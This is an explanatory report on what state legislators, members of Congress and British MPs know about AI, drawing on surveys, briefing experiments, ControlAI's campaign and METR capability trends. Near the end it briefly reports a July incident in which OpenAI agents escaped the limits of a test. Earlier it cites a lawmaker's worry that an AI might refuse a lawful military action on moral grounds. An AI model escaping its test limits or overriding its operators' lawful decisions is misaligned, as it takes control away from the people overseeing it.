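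The broadest recent sample of state legislators comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which a journal accepted in September 2025. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University and his co-authors surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states, less than 2% of all state legislators. They were studying whether AI was becoming a partisan issue, not how much legislators knew about it.

Interviews give more direct evidence of what legislators' offices know. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the AI newsletter Transformer that congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given no further direction. He said technical talent was scarce in Congress, especially among Republicans. His account may understate what aides know, because those who already know the subject have less reason to ask him. Transformer's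 *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* also counted 1,346 AI bills that legislators in 48 states introduced in 2026.

In March 2026 the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* that state legislators had had little chance to study the costs and benefits of AI rules, though they had already introduced more than 800 AI bills that year. The number of bills is weak evidence of haste, since many may copy one another or never get a hearing.

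Members' questions show what concerns them about AI. At a 2026 House Oversight subcommittee roundtable with AI executives and academics, one member asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to make pornographic images in a person's likeness. Another worried that an AI system might refuse a lethal military action on moral grounds, and a third raised AI's energy use. These examples come from an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office. The article's headline also mentions fears of "destruction", so the discussion evidently touched on severe harm too.

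The only survey question that directly asked British members of Parliament (MPs) about their understanding of AI is out of date, because the 2024 election replaced about half of them. In May 2023, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of more than 100 MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. With about 100 respondents, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way. That figure reflects how well MPs thought they understood AI, and people who know little about a subject often misjudge this. In the same poll, only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*).

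Outsiders' opinions of MPs are even weaker evidence. Hale reports in *The next few months and years will be pivotal* that the consulting firm Teneo found most British technology workers were not sure MPs understood what AI does. Few of those workers have probably discussed AI with an MP.

Using AI doesn't imply understanding it, either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that congressional aides use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, with little oversight. In Britain, PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reported that the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents, then had to add safeguards after journalists got strange answers from it. That experience probably taught him something about controlling AI systems. But an aide who asks a chatbot to explain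 an AI bill is getting a briefing from a product whose maker the bill might regulate.

### Zelizer's experiment with briefings

In *Legislating while Learning*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) tested whether briefings change what legislators do by randomly choosing which bills each legislator was briefed on. He worked with the Veterans Caucus of an unnamed, part-time state legislature with few staff. A caucus staffer met 76 members of the lower house and briefed each on four of 16 bills about veterans. The briefings covered the problem each bill addressed, the current law and the cost, but not which politicians or interest groups supported it.

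Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between legislators and between bills, Zelizer estimated that briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). Almost all of the effect came from legislators who usually supported the sponsor's other bills, which fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of a legislative subsidy.

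Extra support doesn't prove extra understanding, because a friendly visit might win a signature by itself. A better clue is the vote on one bill with a drafting error so serious that powerful interest groups opposed it. The staffer told legislators about the error. Going by Zelizer's percentages, 16 of the 21 legislators who heard this voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the 55 who did not. He chose this bill for separate analysis after the event, so the result is only suggestive, but some legislators do seem to have taken in the content.

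The same legislature had also lost a source of its own expertise when it abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganization, for reasons unrelated to veterans. Afterward, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, while members' support for other kinds of bills did not fall in the same way. These figures are some of the best evidence of what happens to legislators' work when they lose a body that informs them, although they don't come from an experiment and something else may have changed at the same time.

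### Who does the briefing

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) later ran four experiments in two state legislatures for *The Limits of Lobbying*. The first compared the caucus staffer with a citizen advocate for veterans, a disabled veteran whom legislators knew well and who met them in person. The two gave the same information to different legislators, chosen at random. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points after statistical adjustment, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

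In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the president of a college association sent legislators short research reports and asked them to post on social media in support of student aid or building grants. None of these messages had a detectable effect either. Many legislators may never have read the emails, so the comparison between the advocate and the staffer is stronger evidence.

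Deliberation among members can also help. In another study, Zelizer found that discussing bills in a caucus raised support for them, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. This is somewhat encouraging for conveners such as NCSL.

### Congress and Brazil's mayors

The best experiment in Congress tested a service much like the one an intermediary organization provides. Staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked congressional offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then set up meetings with researchers they had trained for the purpose. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 offices to get either this service or links to public resources (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021).

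Over about six months, offices with the service were 23% more likely than those without it to introduce bills that referred to research. They also rated research 7% higher as a way to understand issues, but no higher as a direct basis for designing policy. The trial's coders counted bills that merely called for a study, so the result could reflect a change in wording more than in substance. The service had no effect on how many offices introduced child and family bills.

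*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment, which involved mayors in Brazil. The researchers worked with a nonpartisan confederation of municipalities whose members, like NCSL's, are governments. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending its convention to a 45-minute session on trials showing that reminder letters increase tax payment. About 38% of those invited came.

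Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors were not invited to the session were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. The average effect across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was about 4 points. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, participants gave up the equivalent of about $36 to see a study's results, though about a quarter did not change their beliefs after reading them.

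### How far the experiments apply to AI

A Brazilian mayor can order letters to taxpayers without anyone else's vote, whereas a legislator needs a majority to pass a law. The letters were also cheap, and repeated trials had shown that they worked. There is no comparable trial of a law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans, so a briefer can describe what a frontier AI policy would do but has little evidence of how well it would work.

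Veterans' bills are popular and the state in Zelizer's study had no registered lobbyist for veterans, so legislators had few sources of information on the issue besides the staffer. A legislator working on AI hears from companies, trade associations, unions and safety groups, so one more briefing should matter less. But many legislators have not yet settled their views on AI, which leaves more room for information to change them.

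The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that legislators responded to a staffer who worked for them and ignored an advocate with the same facts. If it does, a memo from NCSL or GAO would change more minds than the same memo from Encode, and a legislature would lose more from cutting its own staff than from an advocacy group closing.

Some California legislators say they want this kind of help. In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a health policy study, participants unanimously called independent research agencies the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into lawmaking. One wanted bill ideas "driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

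### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit, has run the largest documented effort to brief legislators on frontier AI risk. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. It began approaching British parliamentarians in November 2024. A year later, its founder, Andrea Miotti, said most lawmakers still had not heard of superintelligence and its dangers, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Miotti had talked to far more lawmakers than most people have, but he was also promoting a campaign that depends on the claim.

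ControlAI reports briefing more than 150 British parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. Across all countries, ControlAI (2026) reports briefing 279 lawmakers by March 2026, as well as staff in more than 90 US congressional offices. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 125 people who had signed ControlAI's statement by May 5, 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, in nearly equal numbers, and made up about 6% of the two houses' members.

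That is a lot for a small group that relied almost entirely on unsolicited approaches. But it is weak evidence that the signatories understand the risk, for several reasons:

- Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation.
- ControlAI's statement also asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. The governing Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign out of loyalty to it.
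- Signing takes a minute, and a list of former ministers who have already signed makes it feel safe.
- Nobody has published a test of what signatories knew before and after their briefing, or compared them with colleagues whom ControlAI had not yet approached.

ControlAI could make the last comparison itself by choosing at random which parliamentarians to contact first. If an independent researcher then asked the same factual questions of those contacted and those not yet contacted, the difference in their answers would measure what the briefings taught.

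The campaign has clearly drawn attention. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it sparked two debates in the House of Lords and its work led to hearings in Canada's Parliament. The witnesses it names, who include two of its own staff and the physicist Max Tegmark, share its concern about extinction. Members who heard only these witnesses would have learned more about how severe harm might arise than about the arguments that it is unlikely.

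In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers supported a newer proposal, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described a similar bill in the United States. Publicly supporting a ban is politically harder than endorsing a promise already in a manifesto, so it is better evidence of conviction, though people can be convinced of something they understand poorly.

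### How briefings go out of date

Even a good briefing on AI soon goes out of date. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the growth after a briefing is:

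growth = 2^(months since the briefing / 3.6)

The table compares this with the slower pace before 2024, which was about three times a year according to *METR time horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

| Time since the briefing | Growth at the current pace | Growth at three times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 140 days, the length of a regular session in Texas | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
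| 18 months, the time OTA took for its faster full studies | 32 times | 5 times |
| 2 years, the gap between regular sessions in Texas | 100 times | 9 times |

A Texas legislator briefed in March 2025 would have heard that the best models could do about an hour's work. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. At the current pace, they would reach almost 40 hours by the time the legislature meets again in January 2027, so a legislator still relying on the 2025 figure would underestimate them by a factor of nearly 40.

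METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If it were 10% shorter or longer, time horizons would still grow by a factor of between about 65 and 170 in two years. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. The LessWrong post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures showed no slowdown.

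A model that can work unaided for days could attempt a cyberattack with many steps, while one limited to an hour's work would need a person to guide it. But METR tests models on software tasks, not weapons, so a time horizon 100 times longer does not make a model 100 times more dangerous.

Some parts of a briefing stay useful longer than others. The ways a model could help someone make a weapon, or escape its developer's control, change more slowly than models' benchmark scores. An explanation of how airlines report accidents, and what AI companies could learn from it, may stay useful for ten years. An organization could therefore teach the lasting material in a course and send short updates on what models can do.

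Somebody has to write the updates all year round, so interruptions do a lot of damage. About six months passed between the end of the Wilson Center's technology courses and their formal handover to Meridian. At the pace METR currently measures, the length of task that models can complete would have tripled in that time.

The flawed bill in Zelizer's study suggests that outdated information can change votes. Its sponsor corrected the drafting error after the briefings but before the vote, so the legislators who withheld support were probably reacting to a problem that no longer existed.

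### Hearings, companies and government institutes

A skeptic could reply that legislators can learn from many other sources. Companies often brief them, donor-paid fellows work in their offices, and committees can summon almost any expert. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, alongside Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Members could compare their views directly, and the committee published the transcript.

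Some legislators have also learned about the subject from events. In spring 2026, after a developer withheld a model it considered too dangerous to release, journalists asked members of Congress for their reactions. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) quoted Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, saying of the technology, "It's here." He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a federal program to evaluate advanced AI.

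Hearings can teach legislators only so much, because only the committee's members attend, aides often write the questions, and time is short. In April 2026, the chair of a British hearing on AI and jobs opened by describing the frontier AI race as a "global competition to build and control the most advanced AI systems" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The description is accurate, but it was probably prepared text, and the transcript can't show how many of those present could have explained it.

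Britain has a stronger source in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government's modeling of frontier risk was adequate, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the institute and its work with national security experts and companies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the exchange. The institute has technical staff who can examine a model before its release, which outside groups usually lack. But it answers to ministers, so the government decides how its findings reach Parliament.

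Committees can press the government for more information. On September 4, 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update on a July incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) refers to press coverage of the incident. The committee had evidently learned of it from the news and was still seeking the government's account more than a month later.

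The American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, is more exposed to political change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward national security and competition with other countries. An advisory body inside the executive branch has steady funding and can get access to models, but a president can change what it works on without asking Congress.

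### New York's RAISE Act

The best argument that legislators know enough is that two states have passed laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced the RAISE Act, and the legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025.

The bill originally required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53's. The new text cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York kept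 a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days, and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

Some of the expertise behind the bill came from Bores, an unusual legislator who has a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir before he entered politics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier worked on California's SB 1047, also helped. The final text also drew on the academics' report behind SB 53. Because some of the same people informed both this law and SB 53, the two are not independent evidence that state legislators understand frontier AI.

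No public record shows what the other members of New York's legislature knew when they voted. They may not have needed to know much. In another experiment, Zelizer found that legislators take far more of their positions from colleagues than earlier research had suggested. A few informed sponsors can be enough to pass a technical law if their colleagues trust them. A legislature that relies on one such member can lose that expertise when the member seeks another office, as Bores did.
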